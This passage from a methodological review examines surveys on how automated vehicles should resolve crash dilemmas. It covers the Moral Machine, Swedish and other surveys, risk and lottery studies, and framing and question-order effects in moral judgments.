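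Overall, though, the differences appear systematic. Countries that are culturally closer to the United States in the World Values Survey also tend to have more similar Moral Machine results (a correlation of 0.49). Players in countries with greater economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally, and players in countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues don't claim to know the causes of these patterns.

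### A Swedish survey with a falling rock

In the spring of 2017, a few months before the Moral Machine data end, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) ran a much smaller survey of Swedes that covered one dilemma in depth. For *Should it stay, or swerve?*, they invited 2,500 members of a University of Gothenburg survey panel, stratified by sex, age and education, and 1,317 people made 12,815 choices.

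An automated vehicle with one to five passengers is driving at the speed limit. One to five pedestrians are on a crosswalk, but already in the other lane, so the vehicle doesn't need to slow down for them. Then a huge rock falls onto the road. If the vehicle continues, it hits the rock and all the passengers die. If it swerves, it kills all the pedestrians. Respondents saw a table with ten combinations of passengers and pedestrians and, as impartial, uninvolved observers, stated how the vehicle should be programmed for each. They could leave a row blank, and did so in under 3% of cases.

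Habla and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions, in which the pedestrians were either adults who were not at fault, adults crossing on red, or ten-year-old children who were not at fault.

| | Adults, not at fault | Adults crossing on red | Children, not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that killed the passengers | 78% | 61% | 89% |
| Choices that saved the larger group, where there was one | 67% | 66% | 64% |
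| Respondents who always killed the passengers | 53% | 36% | 66% |
| Respondents who always saved the larger group | 24% | 23% | 13% |
| Passengers' lives worth one additional pedestrian's | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.45 |
| Passengers needed to justify killing one pedestrian | 4.4 | 2.4 | 5.9 |

The last two rows come from a logit model with separate weights for a passenger's death, a pedestrian's death and the decision to continue. The ratio of the first two weights is the exchange rate between lives. The third gives continuing a head start, which Habla and colleagues convert into passengers. In the first version the head start is worth about 3.3 passengers, so the average respondent is indifferent when

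passengers = 3.3 + 1.05 × pedestrians

With one pedestrian, this gives a threshold of about 4.4 passengers, so the vehicle should swerve if it has five passengers but not if it has four. With two pedestrians, the threshold is 5.4, more passengers than the vehicle ever carried in the survey. If the only pedestrian is a child, the vehicle should not swerve even with five passengers.

Habla and colleagues conclude that the average respondent values passengers and pedestrians equally "at the margin" when nobody is to blame. Within their model, the exchange rate of 1.05 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.17) supports this. But 53% of respondents in that version always killed the passengers, and another 8% always killed the pedestrians. These people may have followed a rule that ignores numbers, so their answers reveal little about how they would trade one life for another. The equal valuation therefore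 depends heavily on the remaining respondents and on the model's assumptions about those who always made the same choice.

The head start is also hard to interpret because, in this survey, continuing always spares the pedestrians and swerving always kills them. A respondent who wants to protect pedestrians therefore gives the same answers as one who thinks the vehicle shouldn't change course. Habla and colleagues call the head start "swerve aversion" but acknowledge both explanations. The Moral Machine can separate the two explanations because it randomized whether the pedestrians were in the vehicle's path.

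### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that people give children more protection and jaywalkers less, and that respondents' own characteristics made little difference. Awad and colleagues examined six characteristics, including age, income and religiosity, and none reversed any of the nine preferences.

The results of the first Swedish version and the Moral Machine differ sharply over passengers and pedestrians. In the Swedish version, respondents chose to kill the passengers in 78% of choices and the pedestrians in 22%, a gap of 0.56. This gap is larger than the effect of age in the Moral Machine, where sparing pedestrians and staying on course had the two smallest effects.

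Sampling could be part of the reason, but differences in design probably matter more. Within each Swedish version, only the numbers varied, so respondents had little else to base their choice on. Moral Machine players often saw passengers and pedestrians who also differed in age, sex or species, and whenever one of those differences decided a player's choice, it weakened the measured effect of being a pedestrian. The source of the danger also differs, because the rock threatens only the vehicle and swerving moves the threat onto people who were safe, whereas Moral Machine pedestrians were often already in the vehicle's path.

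The studies' disagreement about the number of lives is less obvious. The number of lives had the second-largest effect in the Moral Machine, and two thirds of the Swedish choices also saved the larger group. But many of those Swedish choices would have been the same if respondents had ignored group size, because the larger group consisted of pedestrians. The odds of saving the larger group were about ten times as high when pedestrians were in the majority as when passengers were in the majority by one.

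### Who answered

The Moral Machine's players chose to visit its website. MIT News quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, as saying that they wanted to collect data and also to engage the public, which a game shared among friends does well. Among the players who gave their details, 27% were women, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college.

A sample of millions nearly eliminates random error, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who visit the website and people who don't. The age effect's standard error of 0.0008 shows only how precisely the effect is estimated for visitors. If the age effect among people who never visit were 0.35, data from another ten million visitors would not reveal it.

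Awad and colleagues tried to check how much the makeup of their sample matters by reweighting the American players who had filled in the survey to match the census in age, sex, income and education. The effects hardly changed, except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which is also where the Swedish survey differs. This is reassuring about those four traits, but reweighting assumes that a 60-year-old woman who plays the Moral Machine thinks like one who doesn't. People who seek out a game about who should die may be unusual in ways the census doesn't record.

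Their other defence is that the players resemble the people most likely to buy automated vehicles early. This resemblance is useful if the aim is to get the vehicles accepted, but not if the aim is to find a rule that is fair to everyone at risk.

The Swedish sample is better evidence of what a population thinks, though it covers only one population and represents it imperfectly. Just over half of the people invited, all of whom already belonged to a survey panel, were included in the analysis. These respondents earned more than the average Swede (about 31,000 kronor a month against 25,000), and 2% were unemployed, against 7% of the population. The sample also had an upper age limit of 75, which excluded the oldest pedestrians.

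## Changing the answer options, the certainty of harm and the time to answer

Moral Machine players had to spare one group and sacrifice the other, so they could not answer that a vehicle should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that many people would have given this answer, and tested this by adding it as an option.

### An option to treat people equally

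For their main study, Bigman and Gray recruited people in the United States and Britain who roughly matched the two populations in age, sex and ethnicity. They analysed 2,352 people's answers after excluding 647 people who failed an attention check. Participants answered eight questions about policy, one for each Moral Machine factor except species. For age, they said whether automated vehicles should kill children and save elderly people, or the reverse. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could also answer that vehicles should "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

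Among participants who could choose only between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. Among those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% wanted vehicles to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted the same for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer people.

Both figures on sex can reflect the same opinion. Random assignment should have made the two groups' views similar, so only about 2% of the forced group can have wanted sex to count. At least 87% of the rest of that group still picked women, so they apparently had a preference that they didn't want a vehicle to act on. The preference may also have been weak. Sparing women was one of the weaker preferences in the Moral Machine, but even a weak preference determines the answer when the options differ only in sex.

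Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. The first two answers contain the word "kill" and the third does not, which makes the third more attractive. They point out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately.

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In their second study, 843 Americans could answer that the vehicle should decide whom to save and kill without considering the feature in question. Most chose this answer for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted vehicles to favour law-abiding people over lawbreakers. Awad and colleagues note that, on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Some of the drop may come from the different sample, a paid online panel.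 The wording probably matters, but it can hardly explain such large majorities.

In the third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a vehicle that decided using only circumstances, such as how many people were at risk, to one that also used personal features. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the second vehicle used age, sex and status together, so a participant who wanted to protect children but not executives had to accept all of these features or none.

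Awad and colleagues also argue that players who wanted equality could have ignored age and decided by another feature. If millions had done so, age would have come last among the nine factors. But the forced answers about sex suggest that people who want equality don't necessarily ignore a feature when they choose.

Their better evidence comes from sliders that players could set after the 13 dilemmas. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 players, equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians against passengers, but not for species, number, age or legality. Players' slider settings clearly contradicted their choices in the dilemmas only on status, where they had favoured high-status characters but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

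Each slider started at the preference estimated from the choices the player had just made. A player who wanted age ignored had to drag the slider to the middle, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants only had to click a labelled answer. The sliders therefore probably understate support for ignoring age, and Bigman and Gray's first wording probably overstates it.

A forced choice measures which option people lean toward when someone has to die, and many such choices show how much one feature matters relative to others. The equality option measures whether people want a vehicle to use the feature at all. A legislator needs to know this first, since a feature that people want excluded needs no weight. But an instruction to "treat them equally" does not determine where the vehicle should steer. It could stay on course, choose at random or decide by some other feature.

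### No preference, and fifteen seconds to answer

In November 2021, another group of researchers showed 406 people recruited online eight drawings of an automated vehicle heading for pedestrians. Participants could have the vehicle continue, have it swerve and endanger its passengers, or say they had no preference. The drawings varied the number of people and the colour of the traffic light, but not age, sex or status. About half of the participants had 15 seconds for each dilemma, and the rest had no time limit. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, which made no significant difference.

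Participants wanted the vehicle to swerve in 62.5% of answers and to continue in 18.6%, and had no preference in 18.9%. "No preference" was most common when there were as many pedestrians as passengers. It was much rarer than equal treatment was in Bigman and Gray's studies, but the two answers mean different things, because someone who believes that a vehicle must treat everyone equally does have a preference.

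Participants with a time limit were more likely to choose swerving, which the researchers attribute to an instinct to avoid obstacles. The pressure was mild, since people in a small pretest needed 15.5 seconds on average. The researchers did not count late answers, and about 90 of the 3,248 possible answers are missing. If hesitant participants would have answered "no preference", excluding their late answers made the timed group look slightly more decided than it was.

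A time limit makes sense for studying human drivers because it can show what people would do at the wheel, and perhaps what they would forgive in another driver. But the people who decide in advance what an automated vehicle should do can take months, consult others and change their minds. A fifteen-second limit gives respondents more time than a driver has at the crosswalk and much less than a legislator has. If people choose differently after more thought, their later answer is the better candidate for a rule.

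In the last part of the survey, participants read six descriptions of automated vehicles and rated how likely they were to use each one. The first two described technical capabilities, the next two reported crashes, and the last two described benefits and compared the vehicles' crash record with that of human drivers. Willingness to use the vehicles fell when the crash reports began and rose with the comparison. The descriptions gave participants different facts, though the researchers call the difference framing. Learning that humans crash more often is a good reason to reconsider. Everyone also read the descriptions in the same order, so part of the rise could be a rebound from the crash reports.

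### Replacing certain death with risk

A real vehicle at the crosswalk could not predict with certainty that the child would die. Krügel (2024) explains in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that the result of a crash depends on the road, the weather, the speed and weight of other vehicles and the health of the people involved. The vehicle cannot determine any of these for certain, so it can only choose between actions with different probabilities of harm.

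The same is true of low-stakes situations like the wheelchair story. Each risk is tiny, but if the chance of a collision is one in a million and vehicles meet the situation ten million times, there will be about ten collisions. Krügel cites the philosopher Himmelreich, who doubts that a vehicle with enough control to choose between victims would face an unavoidable crash. That is a good objection to the crosswalk story, but it doesn't apply to these small risks.

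A simple way to score a path x is by its expected harm:

H(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) · sᵢ(x)

Here pᵢ is the probability of hitting road user i, and sᵢ is the severity of the resulting injury. Suppose one path has a 10% chance of killing the child and the other has a 20% chance of bruising the adult. A vehicle that only minimises the probability of a collision takes the first path. If a death counts as 100 and a bruise as 1, the expected harms are 10 and 0.2, and a vehicle that minimises expected harm takes the second path.

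In three online studies, Krügel and Uhl (2022, *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*) found that participants wanted vehicles to balance the probability of an accident against its severity, rather than simply minimise the probability. This held even when the vehicle was only distributing minor risks. Krügel reports that both probability and severity also mattered to participants in a second project. These results count against a rule of only avoiding collisions, but they are consistent with many different ways of weighting probability against severity.

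In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues asked 1,638 participants across two studies about vehicles whose actions had uncertain consequences. Participants preferred the vehicle to stay in its lane and brake hard, whether or not this was expected to give the best outcome. In the crosswalk story the brakes fail, which rules out this answer, and the 2021 survey deliberately excluded an emergency stop. Such dilemmas therefore measure what people choose when their preferred option is unavailable.

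*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) is the most detailed study of risk. In four experiments, Americans programmed their own vehicle for a scenario in which five pedestrians suddenly cross the road in a tunnel. The vehicle could drive into the wall, putting the participant at risk of serious injury or death, or into the pedestrians, putting them at risk instead.

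In the first experiment, 94 participants faced the same risk as the pedestrians, which varied from 10% to 90%. They chose to hit the wall less often as the risk rose. If the stated risk applies to each pedestrian, driving on causes five times as many expected injuries as hitting the wall at every risk level, so someone who only wanted to minimise expected injuries would have chosen the wall every time. Participants seem to have become more protective of themselves as the danger grew.

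The second experiment varied the two risks separately for 276 participants. They chose the wall more often when the pedestrians' risk was high and their own was low, and their own risk had a slightly larger effect.

In the third, 111 participants could set how high the risk to pedestrians had to be before the vehicle should steer towards the wall instead. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it, so participants seemed willing to accept a larger risk themselves to spare the pedestrians a smaller one.

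This average may not describe any participant's rule, though. De Melo and colleagues counted "always the wall" as a threshold of 0 and "always the pedestrians" as 100. Suppose half of the participants always choose the wall, and the other half choose it only when the pedestrians' risk exceeds their own. The average threshold would then be half the driver's risk at every level (25% when the driver's risk is 50%), although no participant follows that rule.

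In the fourth experiment, 200 participants read what earlier participants had supposedly done. One group read that 55% to 85% had chosen the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and the other read that 5% to 35% had. The first group chose the wall more often. This could be conformity, but a person may also reasonably accept a risk on condition that others do too. Showing participants earlier results is therefore likely to influence their answers.

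### Leaving the decision to chance

In the campus study, the lottery had a low average relevance score, but participants disagreed sharply about it. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) tested whether people would choose a lottery when a better outcome for the group was available. Students first earned about €8.70 on average by doing a tedious task. Some then had to choose between cancelling one person's earnings, cancelling two other people's, or letting a computer pick one of these outcomes with equal probability. The lottery cancels 1.5 people's earnings on average, so anyone who wants to minimise losses should cancel one person's.

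When the decision was hypothetical, 55.8% of the 52 deciders cancelled one person's earnings and 34.6% chose the lottery. Among another 50 deciders, whose choices had real consequences, the shares were 48% and 46%. Bodenschatz and colleagues say the lottery was especially appealing with real money at stake, but with so few deciders, the difference of 11 percentage points in lottery choices could easily be due to chance. We can be more confident that a substantial minority chose the lottery in both conditions.

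The instructions told them that they would learn who lost the money, so they were not simply avoiding knowing what they had done. Bodenschatz and colleagues also asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among the three choices according to how moral each one was. Half gave the most points to the lottery, and 45.8% gave the most to cancelling one person's earnings. The preference for a lottery also appeared when 389 people decided how an automated vehicle should react in an accident.

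Rafiee, in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, gave Australians six crash scenarios, explained the legal position in each, and included the option of having the vehicle choose at random. This was the most popular answer in five scenarios. In the other, a pallet fell from a truck, and the vehicle could injure a well-protected motorcyclist or let its passenger or another motorcyclist die. Most participants chose the injury, which suggests they wanted the vehicle to choose at random between deaths, but not between a death and a broken bone.

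Rafiee argues that a lottery removes bias and makes the vehicle harder to exploit, since pedestrians may become careless if they know the vehicle will always spare them. But the survey called this option an "objective decision system" and said that the vehicle would consider all feasible and justified outcomes before choosing one at random. Some participants may have liked the objectivity or the justification more than the randomness. Rafiee left out the detailed statistics for lack of space, so the size of the majorities is unclear.

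The policy Rafiee draws from the survey chooses at random only when three other principles fail. In one scenario, the vehicle's brakes fail on a mountain road, and it must either hit a bystander or go over a cliff with its passenger. The policy sends it over the cliff, although the most popular answer was to choose at random.

### Judging a decision and judging who may make it

*Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) compared indirect questions about cases with direct questions about a principle. The 529 participants were mostly university students in Asia and South America. For the indirect method, they read 15 cases in which a driver had already hit one group of people to save another, and rated each decision from one to five stars. Some participants rated human drivers, some rated AI drivers, and some rated both. The AI drivers' decisions averaged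 0.10 stars higher than the human drivers', but the difference was not significant.

Each participant then rated a statement that it is acceptable for either experienced drivers or "autonomous cars" to make ethical decisions. The statement about automated vehicles received 0.66 fewer stars than the one about drivers. It received about 0.4 more stars when it began with "Regardless of what society may think, according to your personal opinion", but about the same low rating when it asked for society's view. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko conclude that people who are asked directly for their opinion largely report what they think society believes.

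They estimate the share of society's view in the plain answer as

λ = θ₂ / (θ₂ − θ₃)

where θ₂ and θ₃ are the changes in the rating when the statement asks for the personal view and for society's view. With θ₂ = 0.419 and θ₃ = −0.019, λ is 0.96, so society's view would account for almost the whole answer. The estimate is imprecise, and one version of the analysis gives 1.10, which is impossible for a share. It also assumes that the extra words would not change ratings of human drivers.

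Even when participants gave their personal view, they rated automated vehicles about 0.4 stars lower. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko treat this as aversion to AI, which the indirect method does not show. But the two methods measure different judgments. A participant can agree that the vehicle was right to save three people instead of one and still think that humans should make such decisions. The first judgment helps in writing the rule, and the second is about whether a vehicle should have the authority to apply it.

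The indirect method has its own bias. Three cases involved a driver who hit three people to save one or two of the same age group. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko flagged respondents as "bad" if they gave at least three stars in any of these cases, although they also report results that include these respondents. Three stars meant the respondent was almost indifferent, a natural answer for someone who thinks numbers should not decide.

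### One opinion in seven formats

Suppose a participant thinks that the vehicle at the crosswalk should ignore age, take the path with the lower risk of death, and choose at random if the risks are equal. If she herself had to choose between two certain deaths, she would save the child. Her opinion stays the same in every row of this table.

| Format | Her likely answer | What the data seem to show |
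|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between certain deaths | Save the child | She favours the young |
| The same, with 15 seconds to answer | Save the child, or no answer in time | She favours the young, or nothing |
| Equal treatment as a third option | Treat them equally | Age should not count |
| "No preference" as a third option | No preference, or save the child | She is indifferent, or favours the young |
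| Random choice as a third option | Choose at random | She wants a lottery |
| Rating a vehicle that saved the child | Three stars | She is almost indifferent |
| 30% risk of death for the child on one path, 60% for the adult on the other | Steer towards the child | She favours the adult, if the analysis ignores risk |

If 100 people shared her opinion, age would have an effect of 1, the largest possible, in the forced-choice format and no effect in the equality format. A vehicle programmed with a large enough weight for age, based on the forced choices, would steer towards the adult in the last row even though his risk is higher, and all 100 people would oppose that decision.

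## Effects of wording and question order

The majority preference can reverse when only the wording of the options changes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) report this reversal among students at two North American universities who were given the Asian disease problem.

In one experiment, students imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, described by deaths instead of lives saved. They read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and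 a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme.

### Why "saved" and "die" lead to different choices

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. If the wording is about saving people, the reference point is that all 600 die, so the programmes offer gains. If it is about deaths, the reference point is that everyone lives, so the programmes bring losses.

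Suppose saving x lives has a value of √x and losing x lives has a value of −2√x. These functions are invented, and the example leaves out the part of the theory that replaces probabilities with subjective weights.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 |
| Lives lost | −2√400 = −40 | ⅔ × (−2√600) = −32.7 |

Someone with these values would choose certainty in the first version and the gamble in the second because each further life counts for less than the one before. Researchers often attribute this reversal to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. But the 2 in the formula, which represents loss aversion, multiplies both losses, so changing it to 1 or 5 would not change the choice.

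In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar reversal among 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The scenarios involved a disease and a nuclear meltdown. In the first scenario they read, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the text described the outcomes as deaths, and 32% chose it when the text described them as people saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%.

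Schwitzgebel and Cushman also discuss an objection by Mandel, who thinks that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading the two descriptions mean different things, so it can be rational to answer them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the pattern should then have been just as strong in the second scenario each person read, which had the opposite wording, but those answers were closer to 50%. This is evidence against Mandel's explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because some respondents may have wanted their second answer to match their first.

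A traffic scenario can have the same structure. One path might be certain to injure one of three pedestrians, while the other has a one-in-three chance of injuring all three. More people would probably support the first path if a researcher described it as leaving two pedestrians unharmed rather than as injuring one. This prediction is based on studies of choices about diseases and meltdowns, not on a vehicle survey.

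### "Kill" and "save" in trolley cases

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested wording in dilemmas where one group or another had to die. Half of the participants read a version that used "kill" and half read one that used "save", with identical outcomes. More people agreed with diverting the trolley when the text described this as saving the five workers than when it described it as killing the one on the side track. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, summarise the pattern by saying that "kill" inclines people towards inaction and "save" towards action.

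Because the outcomes in the trolley problem are certain, the explanation of the disease problem does not directly apply. Loss aversion could still matter, because a death presented as a loss may weigh more than a rescue presented as a gain. Attention could also explain the effect, since participants may think more about the group they have just read about, even though they know about both groups from the story. The "save" description of diverting the trolley mentions the five people who benefit, and the "kill" description mentions the one who dies.

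Participants may also take the wording as a hint of the researcher's opinion, for example by reading "kills a pedestrian" as a sign that the researcher disapproves of the manoeuvre. Awad and colleagues objected that Bigman and Gray's equality option was the only one without the word "kill", and this objection fits either of the last two explanations. Mentioning both groups in every option should help if the problem is attention, but would do little if participants are looking for signs of the researcher's opinion.

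Other changes of wording matter less. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) asked online participants to judge the acts in 15 short stories using the word "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Half of the participants saw "morally" before the adjective. Participants were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but the differences were small. Researchers studying automated vehicles should probably worry more about how the options describe victims than about which of these adjectives the question uses.

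### When an earlier dilemma changes a later answer

Petrinovich and O'Neill also reversed the order of their dilemmas. In one set, participants rated their agreement with diverting a trolley, scanning a healthy person's brain to save five patients, and cutting up a healthy person for organs. Both medical procedures would kill the healthy person. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel reanalysed the results in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (2011). On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that dilemma came first and 1.5 when it followed the medical dilemmas. Ratings of the medical dilemmas hardly changed.

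Wiegmann and colleagues suspected a general pattern and ran their own experiment with 50 participants. A runaway train is heading for three railway workers, and an employee called Karl can save them only by causing one other person's death. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether Karl should act in each of five dilemmas. Half of them started with pushing a person off a bridge and ended with diverting the train, and the others judged the same dilemmas in reverse. A separate group of 100 students had each judged a single dilemma. These are the average ratings for three of the five:

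| What Karl would do | Judged alone | Diverting first | Pushing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a person off a bridge | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Drop a person through a trapdoor | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Divert the train with a switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

Of the participants who started with the switch, 32% disagreed with using it, compared with 68% of those who reached it last. Each group had 25 people, so the size of the shift is uncertain (the difference of 1.4 points has a margin of error of about 0.8), but an earlier experiment by Lanteri and colleagues showed a shift in the same direction. There, 94% of participants found diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged it first, compared with 78% when they had just judged the footbridge case. About half accepted pushing the man, whichever case came first.

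Wiegmann and colleagues think their effect was larger because each dilemma differed only slightly from the previous one, which made it hard to see where an unacceptable act had turned into an acceptable one. They did not vary how similar the dilemmas were, so this explanation is untested.

In the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five workers, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits a person on the loop and stops. Somebody redirects a threat, as in the switch case, but a person's body is the means of stopping it, as in the footbridge case. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) summarises a 2012 experiment by Liao and colleagues in which 56% of people who had read the footbridge case first denied that diverting the trolley was permissible, compared with 34% of those who had read the switch case first. Philosophers use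 the loop case to test whether it is wrong to use a death as a means, so an answer that depends on the previous question is poor evidence for either side.

Question order also affects philosophers' answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They repeated the trolley part of the experiment in their 2015 study. Respondents rated diverting a runaway boxcar and either pushing a hiker into its path or using a lever to drop a person there, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Diverting the boxcar received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2, slightly on the bad side of neutral, when it came second.

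Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When people judged diverting first, 24% gave pushing and diverting the same rating, compared with 45% when they judged pushing first. The effects were about as large in philosophers as in other academics, and the sample was big enough to detect even a small difference between the groups. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, states that later studies have confirmed order effects in philosophers.

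The evidence that order also changes people's principles is weaker. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw the side-effect cases first agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the cases in the other order. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a reversal that could easily be chance.

### Why the influence is mostly one-way

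In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, participants who began by disagreeing were more likely to keep their answer through the whole sequence than those who began by agreeing. Of the 25 participants who started with the pushing case, 20 disagreed with it, and 17 of these still disagreed when they reached the switch case. Of the 17 who began by agreeing with the switch case, 11 disagreed by the time they reached the pushing case.

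The limits of the scale do not explain this. Pushing averaged 2.16 out of 6, so people who had just approved of the switch could have rated pushing much higher.

Wiegmann and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people may feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who rejects pushing may think "you must not kill an innocent person" and then apply this rule to the switch, where it also forbids acting. Someone who approves of the switch may not formulate a rule at all, and so has none to apply to pushing. The second is that pushing a person may provoke a strong emotional reaction that influences later judgments and is hard to change, while the switch provokes a weaker one. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

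The asymmetry is a matter of degree. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger sample, the rating for pushing fell from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came after diverting, and the rating for dropping fell from 4.8 to 4.3. An experiment with 25 people per group could easily have missed changes of that size.

If judgments about automated vehicles follow the same pattern, a questionnaire should not open with its most repugnant case. Participants who first judge a vehicle that mounts the sidewalk and kills a bystander to save three people may be less willing to let the vehicle in the crosswalk story steer towards anyone than participants who read the crosswalk story first.

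Mixing mild and severe cases could also skew answers. Christensen and colleagues removed dilemmas about stealing and lying from their collection because these acts may seem less serious next to killing. Gros and colleagues' participants read critical and non-critical scenarios in pairs, so a scratched door may matter less to someone who has just read about a dead pedestrian.

### What comes from vehicle surveys

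Very little of the evidence on question order comes from surveys about automated vehicles. A dilemma's position in a Moral Machine session made little difference to people's answers, but the preceding dilemmas were random, so an effect of one particular dilemma on the next could have averaged out.

Italian psychologists gave 183 people twelve driving dilemmas in random order. As the session went on, participants rated the manoeuvre that saved more people as less acceptable and reported more anger and disgust. This suggests that long questionnaires change people's answers, but it does not show which dilemmas affect answers to which others. The findings about which judgments shift with question order, and in which direction, come from trolley studies.

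The Italian researchers were mainly interested in which choice in a dilemma kills the participant. In most vehicle dilemmas, the choice that saves more people kills the passenger, but in many older dilemmas that don't involve driving, it also saves the person deciding. The researchers wrote vehicle dilemmas of both kinds. In one, four runners appear in front of an automated vehicle, which can hit them or steer into a tree and kill the participant and another passenger. In another, two cyclists appear. If the vehicle goes straight, it kills the cyclists and crashes, killing both people inside, but if it steers onto the sidewalk, it kills only two pedestrians.

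| | Swerving kills the participant | Going straight kills the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to swerve, automated vehicle | 65% | 84% |
| Chose to swerve, human driver | 72% | 85% |
| Moral acceptability of swerving, 0 to 7 | 2.74 | 1.96 |

Swerving always saved more people. Participants chose it less often when it would kill the participants themselves, but rated it as more acceptable in that case. They reported more guilt and shame after choosing to protect themselves, and more anger after choosing to sacrifice themselves.

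The researchers call this manipulation "sacrifice framing", but it is not a framing effect in the strict sense because different people die. In the published examples, swerving kills the vehicle's occupants in one kind of story and uninvolved pedestrians in the other. Participants may have rated swerving lower in the second kind because it kills bystanders, whether or not it also saves the participant. The choices still show that an apparently minor design decision can matter a lot, since a survey using only the first kind of story would find 65% support for saving more people and one using only the second would find 84%.

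Some attempts to influence moral judgments have little effect. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) showed 410 Americans videos of a humanoid robot. Depending on the group, the robot first said its rule was to do whatever helped itself, helped others, or was logical, good or normal. It then described seven morally ambiguous things it had done, such as harming someone to protect friends, and participants rated how good each action was and how responsible the robot was for it.

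The robot's stated rule had no significant overall effect on either rating or on trust in the robot. The one exception was the story about harming someone, which participants rated 3.30 out of 7 on average when the robot had claimed to help others and 4.30 when it had claimed to be logical. People may have judged the robot by its own standard, but comparisons between individual groups were not significant, and one result among many tests may be due to chance.

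The null result is limited because only 66% of participants correctly identified the robot's rule and, with about 80 people per rule, the study could have missed a difference of half a point. Like the crash reports in the 2021 survey, a stated rule gives people new information, so we can't infer from this result whether the words "kill" and "save" would affect judgments of robots. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a manufacturer could make a vehicle's conduct seem more moral just by announcing a principle.

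### Whether such effects make moral judgments unreliable

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that in circumstances where framing effects occur, we are not justified in trusting a moral intuition unless we can support it by inference from something else. He reasons that wording and order are irrelevant to whether an act is right, so a person who would judge the same act differently under another wording must be wrong in one of the two cases. He adds that framing effects occur in many circumstances and that we ought to know this.

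Demaree-Cotton accepts that a belief with a high chance of error lacks justification, but points out that Sinnott-Armstrong never measured this chance. She estimates it from the difference between conditions. If 88% of people agree in one order and 66% in the other, 22 of every 100 would have answered differently in the other order. Across 30 significant effects, the average difference was about 20 points, so about 80% of answers would have stayed the same. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of error.

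This average is the closest thing to a pooled estimate for moral judgments in this literature, but it is rough. It ignores sample size and omits the table's 12 non-significant comparisons. Including the differences observed in those comparisons would lower the average to about 16 points. The table also excludes the Asian disease problem, where the shift was 50 points, because that problem asks for a choice rather than a moral judgment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing experiments in general, which found that effect size did not differ significantly by type of participant.

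Demaree-Cotton's method also assumes that everyone who responds to a frame moves in the same direction. If a wording turned 30 of 100 people against swerving and 10 in favour of it, the totals would differ by only 20 points even though 40 people had changed their answers, so her 20% is a minimum. But a person whose answer changes between two wordings may be right under one of them, so the chance that framing causes an error can be lower than the chance that it changes an answer.

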